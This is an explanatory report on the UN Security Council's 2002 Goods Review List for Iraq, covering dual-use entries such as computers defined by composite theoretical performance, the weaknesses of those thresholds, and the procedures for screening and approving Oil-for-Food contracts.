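The entry for chip-making equipment is the most awkwardly drafted of the additions. It covers items specially designed to make, package, test or design chips "with a minimum feature size of 1.0 micrometers", including masks, light-sensitive coatings and machines that attach chips to their packages. Leading manufacturers had reached that size by the end of the 1980s, so the aim was presumably to keep even outdated factories under review.

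But the entry does not specify whether 1.0 micrometre is an upper or a lower limit. The borrowed entry for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, specifies "0.5 µm or less". The drafters also placed the new entry under a heading for semiconductor test equipment, although much of the equipment in the entry does no testing. An expert at UNMOVIC could guess what the drafters meant, but a supplier with a machine that made coarser chips could have argued with some justification that the machine was not on the list.

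The trailer item in the annex is much clearer. It covers low-bed trailers and loaders that can carry more than 30 tonnes and are at least 3 metres wide. A trailer of that size can carry a tank, but also an excavator or a large electrical transformer. Capacity and width are both easy to check. Holds on trucks had rested on open questions about how much weight a vehicle could bear, and for this one kind of trailer the committee now had a 30-tonne threshold.

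### What the Council gained and lost by borrowing

Borrowing from existing lists saved much drafting. The negotiators had six months between resolution 1382 and the date for adopting the list, and they used that time to negotiate which goods to include. They could not have settled from scratch how to measure the accuracy of a lathe, but specialists had already done so. Russia belonged to Wassenaar, so it would have been awkward for it to reject definitions as unworkable when it had accepted them for its own exports.

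Officials in many exporting countries also knew the text. In December 2001 the Council of the European Union's *List of Dual-Use Items and Technology* (2001) combined the Wassenaar controls with those of the missile, nuclear and Australia groups in a single annex. A rule in the Federal Register (2000) had already updated the United States control list to match earlier Wassenaar revisions, and it named an official to contact about each technical category. A European or American company that sold machine tools had probably classified them already and could reuse much of that work in an application for Iraq.

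The reviewers in New York benefited less from the existing lists. UNMOVIC had worked on the banned weapons, and Section E now required its staff to judge radars, lasers and marine engines too. They had detailed definitions, but the people with the most experience applying them worked for national governments.

A more serious difficulty is that Wassenaar members wrote their list for a different purpose. SIPRI quotes a founding document under which the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Its members agree on which goods to control, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. A strict threshold does limited harm if officials review a sale and usually approve it. The same threshold did the buyer much more harm once the drafters copied it into the Goods Review List, because the sale then went to a committee where any one of fifteen members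 could stop it.

Some Council members, most importantly China, had also had no part in writing the borrowed text. China was outside Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, according to research published by the UK government, although it had moved some of its own export controls closer to theirs. It did have a chance to object to the borrowed text before endorsing the list in June 2001. Members elected for two-year terms had less influence, because the permanent members settled most of the list among themselves.

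Borrowing was on balance a sensible choice, and the worst drafting in Section E is in the parts that the drafters did not borrow. Wassenaar members had written exclusions into their entries to exempt civilian goods they did not want to control. When the drafters lowered thresholds for Iraq, they sometimes dropped those exclusions and put little in their place. They could have kept the stricter limit on signal analysers and still exempted a certified telephone project, as the Council had proposed in November 2001.

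### The objection that ordinary goods were on the list

Critics could fairly object that a system meant to speed up civilian trade now named ordinary civilian products as suspect. The Iraqi ambassador's complaint about computers and crop-sprayers was partly accurate, because the list includes both, but only models that meet certain specifications. Fibre cable is a stronger example because its threshold is so low. In July 2002 a British member of parliament asked whether the sanctions covered it, and Denis MacShane, a Foreign Office minister, confirmed that they did (Hansard, 2002).

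The objection matters most for infrastructure. Waterworks and power stations use valves, control systems and communications cable, and holds had done much of their damage in these sectors. A longer list of suspect goods gave a cautious member more items to object to, and any objection carried more authority because the Council itself had now agreed that the item had a possible military use.

MacShane's answer also included the usual reply that the UN Secretariat automatically approved everything not on the list. Aita (2001), in *UN Security Council Renews Iraqi Oil-for-Food Program*, a report for the US government's information service, likewise emphasised that many civilian imports would no longer need UN review. McMahon wrote that the new list would "sharpen the focus on Iraq's military capabilities". On this view, the length of the list matters less than what happens to goods that are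 not on it. Under the old system, a product could be held without appearing on any list.

The reply holds for the list as a whole. Doubling the length of the 1051 lists did not double the number of goods the committee reviewed, because it had already been reviewing most of the goods in Section E. It no longer had to review ordinary water pumps, school furniture or most vehicle parts.

It does much less for someone who wanted to buy fibre cable. That buyer still faced the same fifteen members and the same veto, for a product that most other countries could import without difficulty. The drafters could have reduced the problem by exempting cable for certified civil networks or by setting the limit at a length that would matter to an air-defence system. But Iraq might then have diverted the cable, and with no inspectors in the country to trace it, the United States had little reason to offer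 either change.

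## Defining a computer on the list

Suppliers could sell Iraq most computers without the sanctions committee's approval. To find out whether a machine was on the list, a supplier had to calculate its composite theoretical performance (CTP), a measure of speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Digital computers above 28,000 Mtops needed review. The measure and the figure came from the Wassenaar list, and the US export rules printed in the Federal Register in March 2002 describe computers in almost the same words.

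### Which machines and chips needed review

The main computing entries in the United Nations' *Goods Review List* (2002) are in Section E, under electronics and computers.

| Entry | Goods | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.3.b | Digital computers | CTP above 28,000 Mtops |
| 4.A.3.c | Assemblies specially designed to combine processors | Combined CTP above 28,000 Mtops |
| 4.A.3.d | Graphics accelerators | Above 200 million three-dimensional vectors a second |
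| 4.A.3.g | Equipment for linking computers | Above 1.25 gigabytes a second |
| 3.A.1.a.3 | Microprocessors that handle 32 bits or more at a time | CTP of 6,500 Mtops or more |
| 4.A.4 | Neural, optical and systolic array computers | None |
| 3.A.1.a.9 | Neural network chips | None |

The limit was much lower for a chip sold separately than for a finished computer. A supplier needed approval to ship a 7,000-Mtops processor on its own, but could ship a computer containing four of them without review. The reason may be that a buyer can put a loose chip into a weapon as easily as into an office machine.

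Some processors needed review even if they scored below 6,500 Mtops. For example, chips with several ports for exchanging data directly with other processors at more than 150 megabytes a second needed review because engineers can build a parallel computer out of many of them. Technology for designing or making processors needed review if the processors scored 530 Mtops or more, less than a tenth of the limit for the chips themselves.

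Some computers were on the list whatever their speed. These included computers designed to work below −45°C or above 85°C, and fault-tolerant computers, which keep running when a part fails. The fault-tolerance entry excluded common precautions, such as a second computer that stands by in case the first breaks down. Encryption hardware could also put a slow computer on the list, unless an exclusion applied.

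Three types of computer had no threshold: neural computers, which imitate networks of brain cells in hardware; optical computers, which calculate with light; and systolic arrays, which are grids of simple processors that pass data to their neighbours. In 2002 these were mostly specialised or experimental machines, so listing them by type probably inconvenienced few civilian buyers. It also spared suppliers a calculation. But listing by type relies on the terms keeping their meaning. Section E defines "neural computers" but not "neural network integrated circuits". Many ordinary phones now contain circuits that their makers call neural processors, and a literal reading of the entry for neural network integrated circuits could cover these.

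### Calculating a computer's score

Section E has a seven-page technical note on the CTP formula. The calculation starts from the "computing element", typically one arithmetic unit inside a processor, and has three steps.

1. Find the calculating rate, R. For a unit that does floating-point arithmetic (the kind that most engineering simulations use), R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds for one addition or one multiplication, whichever is faster. For whole-number arithmetic, the formula normally counts an addition as only a third of an operation.
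2. Adjust for word length, WL, which is the number of bits in each number. The factor is L = 1/3 + WL/96, and the unit's theoretical performance is TP = R × L.
3. Add the units together. If they share memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others counts for three quarters: CTP = TP₁ + 0.75 × (TP₂ + TP₃ + … + TPₙ).

The word-length factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 5/12 for 8-bit numbers. It falls more slowly than bit length, whereas the current US chip controls count operations in direct proportion to bit length. If a unit can work at several lengths, the supplier must use the one with the highest score. For example, a unit that does one 64-bit operation per cycle but two 32-bit operations scores a third higher at 32 bits, so the supplier must use that score.

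A unit that completes one 64-bit floating-point operation per cycle at 2 gigahertz takes 0.0005 microseconds per operation, so R is 2,000. L is 1, so TP is 2,000 Mtops. In a machine with shared memory, each additional identical unit adds 1,500 Mtops. A machine with 18 units scores 2,000 + 17 × 1,500 = 27,500 Mtops, and the supplier can sell it without committee review. Adding a nineteenth unit raises the score to 29,000 Mtops and makes the machine a listed item.

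Real processors usually contained more than one computing element. A chip that could add and multiply in the same cycle counted as two, so at 2 gigahertz it scored 3,500 Mtops. Nine such chips would make up the eighteen units in the example.

As with pumps, a computer could be classified without running it. The supplier based the calculation on the shortest execution times that the manufacturer certified. If a manual or brochure claimed that the processors worked simultaneously, the calculation had to assume that they did, so an exaggerated claim in a sales brochure could put a machine over the limit.

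### Computers joined by a network

In some large computers, each processor has its own memory and exchanges data with the others through specially designed hardware. The formula counts these processors too, but gives less weight to those added as the machine grows, presumably because big machines lose more time moving data. The coefficient is 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. It can fall further if the data channels are slower than 20 megabytes a second.

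Under Note 4, however, a supplier does not add up machines that a local area network connects, or machines linked by any connection that relies on software. The same units from the example therefore get very different results:

| Connection between the 2,000-Mtops units | 19 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 29,000 Mtops | 150,500 Mtops |
| Specially designed channels, 20 megabytes a second or faster | 29,000 Mtops | 119,300 Mtops |
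| Local area network | 2,000 Mtops each | 2,000 Mtops each |

An Iraqi buyer could in principle have ordered a hundred ordinary computers and networking equipment, none of it above the speed limit, and connected them in Baghdad. Engineers elsewhere were already building such clusters. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) records that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the limit the Council later adopted. The auditors quote an analysis in which Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

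The entry for linking equipment did little to stop this. It covered only equipment faster than 1.25 gigabytes a second, ten times the speed of gigabit Ethernet, which was then a fast office network. It also exempted the controllers that connect a computer to a network. The buyer would have had to avoid optical fibre, which was on the list at almost any length, but copper cable works well enough inside one building.

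The value of a cluster to a weapons programme is less clear. According to the Livermore analysis, clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel computers of their type, and linking the machines added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. But officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a vendor's software did on a commercial machine. Some problems also cannot be split into parts that run side by side.

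US departments disagreed about what clustering meant for export controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports the State Department's view that clustering had made it impossible to control fast computers effectively. The Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster could not match a stand-alone machine. These views are partly compatible, since a cluster can be worse than a stand-alone machine and still be good enough for many purposes.

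Note 4 is easier to defend as a rule for suppliers than as a barrier to weapons work. Without it, almost any large office network would have counted as a supercomputer, and whether one more desktop computer was on the list would have depended on what the buyer already owned, which the supplier might not know. A limit on how many unlisted computers one buyer could order would have addressed clusters more directly, but the computing entries of May 2002 did not include one.

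### Computers built into other equipment

Many machines contain a computer that the buyer never uses on its own. Under the note to entry 4.A.3, such a computer has the same control status as the equipment that contains it if the equipment cannot work without it and the computer is not a "principal element". In Wassenaar usage, a principal element is one that accounts for more than 35 per cent of a system's value.

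Suppose a supplier sells a cement works with a control computer rated at 30,000 Mtops. The computer needs no separate review if the works is not on the list, cannot run without it and costs far more than the computer. The cost condition stops suppliers from attaching a supercomputer to cheap equipment and selling the whole thing as unlisted. A slow computer that controls a listed lathe, however, needs approval as part of the lathe.

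Equipment for processing signals or enhancing images gets more generous treatment. If the manufacturer designed it specially for another product and limited it to the functions that product needs, it has the same status as that product, even when it makes up most of the value. Standard computers for running or billing a telephone system likewise count as part of the system. A supplier determines the status of a chip permanently programmed for one job from the equipment it is meant for, and uses the chip's own specifications only if that equipment's status is unknown.

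These rules meant that the committee did not have to review a great deal of industrial equipment just because it contained electronics. A buyer might still have removed the computer after delivery, but buying a whole cement works just to get its computer would have been expensive.

### How high the threshold was

In spring 2002, US companies could sell China much faster computers than other companies could sell Iraq without committee review. According to the Federal Register, from March 2002 the United States let exporters ship computers of up to 190,000 Mtops, up from 85,000, without an individual licence to its "Tier 3" countries, which included China, India and Russia.

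| Rule in spring 2002 | Computers that needed permission |
|---|---|
| Goods Review List | Above 28,000 Mtops |
| Wassenaar list | Above 28,000 Mtops |
| US exports to China, India and Russia | Above 190,000 Mtops |
| US exports to Iraq | From 6 Mtops |

US rules for Iraq were far stricter than the UN list. Almost every computer on sale exceeded 6 Mtops, and a White House fact sheet reproduced by the Acronym Institute described the policy as "a virtual embargo" on computer exports to Iraq and six other countries. The UN threshold therefore mattered mainly to suppliers outside the United States.

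The 190,000 figure is also less permissive than it looks. A company still needed a licence to sell a slower computer to anyone working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles in a Tier 3 country. The UN committee reviewed neither the buyer nor the machine if a computer was below the UN threshold.

The 28,000 Mtops threshold came from earlier export controls and had little to do with Iraq. In August 2000 the US president chose it as the licensing level for Tier 3 countries because the government expected eight-processor computers of about 26,000 Mtops to be widely available early the next year. Wassenaar members adopted the same number that December. The Council copied it eighteen months later, after the United States had raised its own level almost sevenfold.

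Ordinary office computers were well below the limit in 2002, but servers were getting close. According to the president's report of August 2000, a 6,100-Mtops processor was expected that autumn, and a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000. In April 2002 Intel (2002) introduced a 2.4-gigahertz Pentium 4, which it called the world's highest-performance desktop processor. A desktop computer with one of these chips would not have needed review, but the chip alone probably would have, because its predecessors had come so close to 6,500 Mtops. In March 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), the US licensing office, had raised its own level for general-purpose microprocessors from 6,500 to 12,000.

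Larger machines easily exceeded the UN limit of 28,000 Mtops. According to GAO, a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors approached 190,000 Mtops, which implies that about five of them would have passed the limit. The 32-processor servers were still rare, because only one of the ten companies the US government had named as makers was producing them in May 2002. But a bank or a ministry could plausibly have bought a server with five or eight processors.

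The threshold also did not separate civilian from military computing. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 Mtops. In 2001, the US Energy Department judged that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 Mtops would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials admitted to GAO that the 190,000 level was based on the market and what the administration thought it could control, rather than on military applications.

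A threshold low enough to prevent most weapons work would also have covered many ordinary servers and, before long, desktop computers. At 28,000 Mtops, the entry could at best keep Iraq from buying the most convenient machines for such work, and only until ordinary computers caught up.

### Criticism of the measure

US auditors had been pointing out the limits of CTP for years. In principle, a higher score means greater raw speed, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) noted that the score does not show how well a machine will perform on a given application. At a meeting in December 1997, officials, manufacturers and academics found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two, though they still thought the measure adequate for a single computing element.

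By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that the performance score was out of date. It depended mainly on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other parts of the computer. Two computers with the same real performance could therefore get different scores, and only one of them might need a licence.

GAO collected a dozen ideas for a better measure from experts but endorsed none of them. Counting processors would have been simple and would not have needed an update whenever chips got faster, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Regulators could have used Linpack, a standard test program, but a computer's result changes with its operating system, and manufacturers could design around any test that regulators chose. Another proposal was to control only machines fast enough for the published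 list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. That threshold would have risen automatically as computers improved, but it would not have reflected what a weapons designer needed.

A supplier could get around the limit by shipping a computer with one processor and three empty slots, which the buyer could later fill with uncontrolled chips. One idea was to rate the machine at its full capacity, which would have closed this gap but not the larger one that clusters had opened.

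In July 2002 the US commerce secretary, Donald Evans, told the auditors that his department needed a change in the law before it could replace the measure. In February 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003) still found no consensus on what, "if anything", should replace it.

American auditors had already called CTP outdated when the Council adopted it in May 2002, but the negotiators had no agreed replacement. The fixed threshold was a bigger weakness than the formula, because processors were improving quickly.

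### What replaced it

Wassenaar members raised their threshold to 190,000 Mtops and then, in December 2005, agreed to stop using CTP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought the change into US rules in April 2006. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, is in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second, weighted by processor type). It counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and multiplies their rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others.

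The president told Congress that the formula was more accurate and easier to calculate, according to GAO (2006). It drops the sliding coefficients and the separate rules for whole-number arithmetic. Even so, a Commerce Department advisory committee wrote a 32-page manual for exporters, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006).

Computers kept getting faster after the formula changed, and Wassenaar members had to raise the new threshold again in December 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They also kept the old exclusion for machines joined by a local area network.

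Intel still publishes CTP scores for customers in countries that require them. One desktop chip in its budget Pentium Gold range is rated at 218,000 Mtops, nearly eight times the level at which a whole computer for Iraq needed the committee's approval.

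## Processing an application

Under Resolution 1409, OIP registered each contract application and checked that it was complete. Experts at UNMOVIC and the IAEA then compared the goods with the Goods Review List. The sanctions committee, not the experts, decided whether Iraq could buy any goods on the list, but it had no say over goods that were not on it.

The Council annexed the procedures to the resolution and amended them in December 2002 without changing the main deadlines. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Compendium of Procedures for the Processing of Applications* has the amended text. The procedures covered only goods that Iraq paid for from the escrow account.

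### The application form

As before, the supplier's government submitted the application through its mission in New York. The supplier had to provide the contract, the technical specifications and a spreadsheet with a separate line for every item. Suppliers were supposed to point out any item they knew was on the Goods Review List.

Suppliers had to fill in standard information sheets for 25 kinds of goods, including computers, heavy vehicles, pumps, valves and vaccines, according to the United Nations' *Minimizing Delays in Contract Approval*. OIP could refuse to register an application if a sheet was missing. Suppliers also had to state on the form who would use the goods and for what purpose. A brief answer was enough for most goods, but the UN warned that the committee might delay or reject a listed item if the supplier gave too little detail about its use.

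Specifications can contain trade secrets. In its *Information for Companies and Delegations*, OIP promised to make every effort to show them only to authorized people, and in December 2002 the Council added a rule that made them "totally confidential". A supplier who was unsure how to fill in the form could not ask OIP directly, because it answered questions only from governments' missions.

### Registration

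The UN Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP) began accepting applications on the new form on 1 July 2002. It had ten working days to review and register each one, and by the end of October it was taking 1.4 days on average, according to its report *The Humanitarian Programme in Iraq Pursuant to Security Council Resolution 986 (1995)* (2002). Of the 2,197 new applications, 292 were initially incomplete, mostly for clerical reasons. Suppliers had not sent the list of goods electronically in 78 cases and had used the old form in 43.

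OIP's own specialists then read the registered application more closely, which took another three days on average. They often had questions for the supplier. At the end of October, 379 applications were waiting for suppliers to reply, which was 9 per cent of those OIP had processed by number and 23 per cent by value. Nearly always, the supplier had not itemised all the goods or had said too little about services such as installation. Suppliers now had to list the contents of every tool kit and set of spare parts. Without that detail, nobody could have checked whether a crate of spares contained a listed valve, but providing it was a lot of work for a supplier selling a whole power station.

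### Screening by UNMOVIC and the IAEA

The application then went to UNMOVIC and the IAEA, whose experts had ten working days to look for military goods and listed items. If they took no action in that time, the application counted as approved.

The committee had already worked under default approval, and in 2002 the Council extended it to the experts. This carried some risk because the default covered the whole application. Read literally, the rule would have approved a listed computer if the experts had been too busy to review it.

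There is no sign that this happened often. Screening took 3.8 working days on average, presumably excluding the time suppliers took to answer questions. In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002), Kofi Annan told the Council that processing times were "well within" the limits. The experts could work quickly partly because they only had to determine whether a pump, for example, met the entry for pumps, and did not have to assess the ministry that wanted it.

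UNMOVIC did most of this work. By the end of October its experts had asked suppliers for more information in 1,158 cases on their own and in 95 together with the IAEA, while the IAEA had done so alone in 29. The nuclear section fills 90 of the list's 302 pages, but few of the contracts seem to have contained anything close to the items in that section.

UNMOVIC had 63 professional staff of 27 nationalities at its New York headquarters at the end of August 2002, according to its quarterly report to the Council in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2002). It had begun screening new contracts in mid-July, had recruited more experts to handle them, and had set up a secure data link to exchange contracts and assessments with the IAEA in Vienna. The headquarters staff numbered 73 in November, according to the next report, in a second *Note by the Secretary-General* (2002), and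 75 in February, according to the *Note by the Secretary-General* (2003).

These totals cover everyone at headquarters, including people preparing for weapons inspections, so fewer people reviewed contracts than the totals suggest. The reports give no separate figure for reviewers. Under the old system, the United States alone had used about 60 officials to assess contracts, while UNMOVIC now did this work for the whole Council. UNMOVIC and the IAEA reviewed 3,148 applications by the end of October, or 35 to 40 every working day. The load was this heavy because they were also re-examining the contracts that had been on hold in May. In late November, UNMOVIC also had to start inspections in Iraq, and the first team of eleven inspectors came from headquarters.

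### Sorting the goods

The experts' findings determined what happened next.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Military goods | The whole application was ineligible unless the supplier removed the goods or persuaded the experts that they were not military |
| Listed item | The supplier received a notice, and the item went to the committee unless the supplier removed it or persuaded the experts that it was not on the list |
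| Anything else | The goods counted as approved |

A supplier had ten working days to respond to a finding of military goods, either by contesting it or by offering to change the contract. Otherwise OIP returned the whole application, even if it also included harmless goods.

OIP sent the supplier of a listed item a form with four options, which the United Nations' *Reconsideration procedures for GRL/687 item(s)* sets out. The supplier again had ten working days to choose one.

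| Supplier's choice | Further time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the experts to reconsider | Up to 10 working days | The experts cleared the item or sent it to the committee |
| Delete or replace the item | Up to 30 days to submit an amended contract | The experts checked that no listed item remained |
| Go straight to the committee | None | The committee decided |
| Ask for an impact assessment | Up to 30 days | The committee decided with the assessment in hand |

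If the supplier did not reply, the item went to the committee anyway. The option of going straight to the committee seems to conflict with the procedures, which did not allow OIP to forward an application until the ten days were over. OIP presumably treated the supplier's request as ending the period early.

To get a reconsideration, a supplier had to provide technical information or an explanation that was not in the original application. Experts appointed by UNMOVIC and the IAEA reviewed it, and their second decision was final, even if the supplier disagreed about what a list entry meant. This hardly mattered for most pumps, because the entry for pumps is precise, but it would have mattered more for chip-making equipment, where the entry is ambiguous.

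An impact assessment covered the humanitarian, economic and security consequences of approving or refusing the item, the risk that Iraq would divert it to military use, and whether the rest of the contract made sense without it. UN observers in Iraq supplied some of the information. The assessment could delay the supplier by up to 30 days, but the committee learned from it, for example, what a waterworks would do without a particular valve. The guidance for suppliers presented the assessment as a way to help the committee approve the item.

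By the end of October 2002, the experts had found listed items in 108 applications. Only 12 of these were waiting for an assessment, and OIP had not yet finished any of those assessments. Nine were under reconsideration, and in 14 the supplier planned to delete or replace the listed item.

### Partial approval

OIP could approve the unlisted goods in a contract while the committee reviewed a listed item, such as a motor. Previously, a hold on one item had delayed the rest of the contract. The approval letter showed the status of each item, and the supplier could ship only the approved ones.

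But the supplier's mission or UN agency had to ask for the letter, and the supplier and the Iraqi buyer had to agree to it and reduce the contract price accordingly. Annan reported in November 2002 that no supplier had used the option, but gave no reason. There had been only about a hundred chances to use it. Some buyers may have had little use for a plant without its control equipment, and others may have preferred to wait a few weeks rather than renegotiate.

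### The committee's decision

The committee had ten working days to approve a listed item, approve it on conditions, deny it or ask for more information. If it did nothing, the item counted as approved.

The committee still had to decide "under existing procedures", so each member kept its veto. But a member could no longer leave a truck on hold for years, because it had to object or ask a question within ten working days. If the committee denied an item, it had to send the supplier's mission an explanation, though the Council did not specify how detailed the explanation had to be.

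After a denial, the supplier had 30 working days to petition the committee with new information. The committee then had five working days to make a final ruling, and the procedures include no default approval at this stage. A glossary by the UN Office of the Iraq Programme describes the petition as going to "the relevant Committee member", so the supplier was in effect appealing to the government that had objected. A supplier who lost, or who did not petition, could still apply again from the beginning with a new or amended contract.

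### Three calendars

The table gives the longest time each step could take for three applications. One is for a heavy truck that meets an entry on the list. Times are in working days, except for the supplier's reply, which the procedures give in calendar days.

| Step | Unlisted pump | Listed truck, no challenge | Listed truck, committee asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIP registers the application | 10 | 10 | 10 |
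| UNMOVIC and the IAEA screen it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Supplier may respond to the notice | – | 10 | 10 |
| Committee considers the truck | – | 10 | 10 |
| Supplier replies to the committee | – | – | 90 ordinary days |
| Committee considers the reply | – | – | 20 |
| Total | 20, or 4 weeks | 40, or 8 weeks | 60 plus 90 ordinary days, or about 25 weeks |

The pump's application would usually have taken much less time, since OIP's averages for registration, its own review and the experts' screening add up to 8.2 working days. The totals also assume that OIP finished both registration and its own review within its ten days. It averaged 4.4 days for the two together, but its guidance set no separate limit for the review after registration.

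The longest wait in the third calendar depended on the supplier. A supplier who answered the committee's question within a week would have had a decision in at most 13 weeks. If the committee then denied the truck, a petition could take another seven weeks.

After an application was approved, the goods could not leave until OIP issued an approval letter, which it did only if the escrow account had enough money. At the end of October, 1,552 approved applications worth $2.98 billion were waiting for funds because Iraq was exporting less oil. Once goods reached Iraq, OIP and the UN Treasury had five working days to tell the bank, which could then pay the supplier. Annan admitted that they did not always meet this deadline and suggested a more realistic one.

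### How an application lapsed

If a supplier did not answer a question within 90 days, the application became "inactive", and the UN did no further work on it until the supplier answered. After another 90 days without an answer, the application lapsed and the supplier had to submit a new one.

The same two periods applied whether the question came from OIP, the experts or the committee. In principle, a supplier could take most of 180 days to reply at each stage and still have a live application. OIP sent reminders to suppliers whose applications risked becoming inactive, and Annan reported that more of them then replied.

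Lapsing was partly a way to clear out dead contracts, since some suppliers had no doubt lost interest in deals they had signed years before. But an application also lapsed eventually if the supplier could not get a specification from a manufacturer, even when the goods were harmless and no one had found them to be on the list.

### Where discretion survived

Default approval put pressure on the experts to act within ten days, but they could stop the clock by requesting information, and they had a new ten days once they received it. They also decided whether the supplier had provided what they wanted. The procedures set no limit on how many times they could ask. An expert who was still unsure on the ninth day could therefore write to the supplier instead of deciding.

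At the end of October 2002, 1,152 applications worth $3.22 billion were waiting for suppliers to send information to UNMOVIC and the IAEA. They made up 37 per cent of the applications reviewed and 54 per cent of their value. Three-quarters of them were contracts from before the change. Suppliers had prepared these without the new information sheets, and missing specifications had often been the reason for the original hold. The figures therefore don't quite support the conclusion that questions had replaced holds. OIP described the questions as attempts to clear up technical ambiguities and expected the number to start falling within three to six months.

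Any committee member could ask for information about a listed item. According to OIP's glossary, that member then had up to 20 working days to review the answer. A government that wanted to delay a truck could ask a question on the tenth day, wait for the reply, take most of the 20 days and then object. The procedures did not restrict what it could ask about, so it could request the truck's axle load or the name of the depot where the buyer would keep it. But if the supplier answered, the member had to object before the 20 days ran out, or the truck was approved by default.

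Committee members kept the right to see approved applications, although they could no longer stop them. On request, OIP sent members copies within three working days, for information only. A government that thought UNMOVIC had misread an entry on the list could use the copies to argue for changing the list, but it could not reverse the approval.

The committee kept full discretion over goods that Iraq bought outside Oil-for-Food, and over gifts and trade-fair samples. UNMOVIC and the IAEA did not screen these applications, so members relied on their own experts. In 2002 the committee processed 8,898 of them, excluding notifications of food and medical supplies, and Pleuger records that it approved 3,847, put 831 on hold and blocked 4,218. Annan thought the lack of screening had led to many unnecessary holds and blocks, and suggested that the Council extend the list procedures to these goods.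 The comparison with Oil-for-Food is imperfect, because members had an extra reason to suspect sales that bypassed the escrow account. Still, suppliers whose applications were blocked could not find out from OIP whether their goods were on the list.

### End-use verification

A committee member that worried about a truck but did not want to refuse it could ask for checks after delivery. The committee then approved the truck on condition that UN observers verified its end use, confirming who had it and how it was being used. The supplier might first have to confirm that the verification could take place, and the item stayed pending until then.

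The committee had used this condition before 2002. By the end of October it had approved 1,233 applications with it since the programme began, worth $2.89 billion, most of them under the old system. Under the new procedures it attached the condition to all of the first 12 applications with listed items that it approved. These included vehicles and vaccines.

Observers made 139,495 visits in Iraq between May and October 2002, but only 4,293 of them, about 3 per cent, were to check end use or end users. Most of the rest concerned food. A separate team inspected oil equipment. Annan expected the checks to become more thorough under the list, because the committee would attach conditions to fewer items.

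The observers also needed Iraq's cooperation to visit sites. The UN had approved 15 applications to supply military hospitals that also treated civilians, all of which required end-use observation. Iraqi officials reached an understanding with the UN on access in June 2001. They later asked the UN to arrange escorts through the Ministry of Defence, and in June 2002 the UN asked for a contact there. In the autumn the UN was still waiting for a reply, and observers had not been able to schedule any visits.

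Verification was a weaker safeguard than refusal, because an observer could report a missing truck only after Iraq already had it. But it was much better for the buyer than a denial, and it let cautious governments approve some goods they might otherwise have refused.

### The fast-track list

At first UNMOVIC and the IAEA had to screen every application, including those for flour and school paper, because the committee had not yet agreed which categories of harmless goods OIP could approve by itself.

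On 11 September 2002 Sevan sent the committee a list of 5,991 items in 12 categories. On 28 October the committee accepted 5,888 of them and removed 103. The removed items were not added to the Goods Review List, but UNMOVIC and the IAEA had to keep screening them. The accepted items became the fast-track list, also called the blue list. UN News reported that it included the food in Iraqis' monthly rations, basic medicines, clothing, seeds, fertilisers, simple building materials, and raw materials for making furniture and medicine in Iraq.

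The list took effect on 1 November under strict conditions, which OIP set out in *"Fast Track" Procedures*. The goods had to match the description on the list exactly, and the application could not contain anything else, even free of charge. If a supplier of exercise books had added a free sample of another product, the whole application would have gone to UNMOVIC. The rule stopped suppliers from slipping an unexamined item into a food contract, and OIP's staff did not have to judge whether an extra item was harmless.

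By 31 December OIP had approved 198 applications worth $327.2 million through the fast track, mostly for food and health. Each supplier probably saved only a few days, since screening had been taking less than four days on average. UNMOVIC may have gained more, because it stopped having to read these contracts just as its inspectors were returning to Iraq.

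## Revising the list

The Council had promised regular reviews in paragraph 5 of resolution 1409, and the first was due by 25 November 2002, when the programme's current phase ended. It had also asked the Secretary-General for recommendations. In his assessment, issued on 12 November, Annan suggested changes to the procedures but not to the contents of the list. The United States was the first to propose changing the list itself.

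### The American request

John Negroponte, the US ambassador, wanted to add atropine, the injectors soldiers use to take it, and equipment for jamming satellite navigation and intercepting radio signals to the list, according to Fox News' *U.S. Wants to Clamp Down on Iraq Imports*. Western diplomats said the Pentagon also wanted to add Cipro, an antibiotic that works against anthrax.

Atropine is a common hospital drug for heart patients, but it is also an antidote to nerve gas, and an army planning to use nerve gas would need it to protect its own soldiers. American officials said Iraq had imported large quantities of atropine and another antidote, obidoxime, over the previous two years. The White House press secretary, Ari Fleischer, said these efforts raised concerns "about Iraq's development of chemical weapons" (quoted in Kerr, *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised*).

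By Friday 22 November, Council experts had broadly agreed to renew the programme for six months and review the list within 90 days. On Monday evening, hours before the programme was due to expire, the United States insisted on renewing it for only 90 days. MEES's *US Insists On Linking Oil-For-Food Program With Revised Goods Review List* (2002) attributes this to a demand from the Pentagon. Many members objected because the programme would then run out in February, which military analysts considered a good time to attack Iraq. The Council instead adopted resolution 1443, which extended the programme by nine days to 4 December, in a five-minute meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq's 'Oil-for-Food' Programme Until 4 December* (2002).

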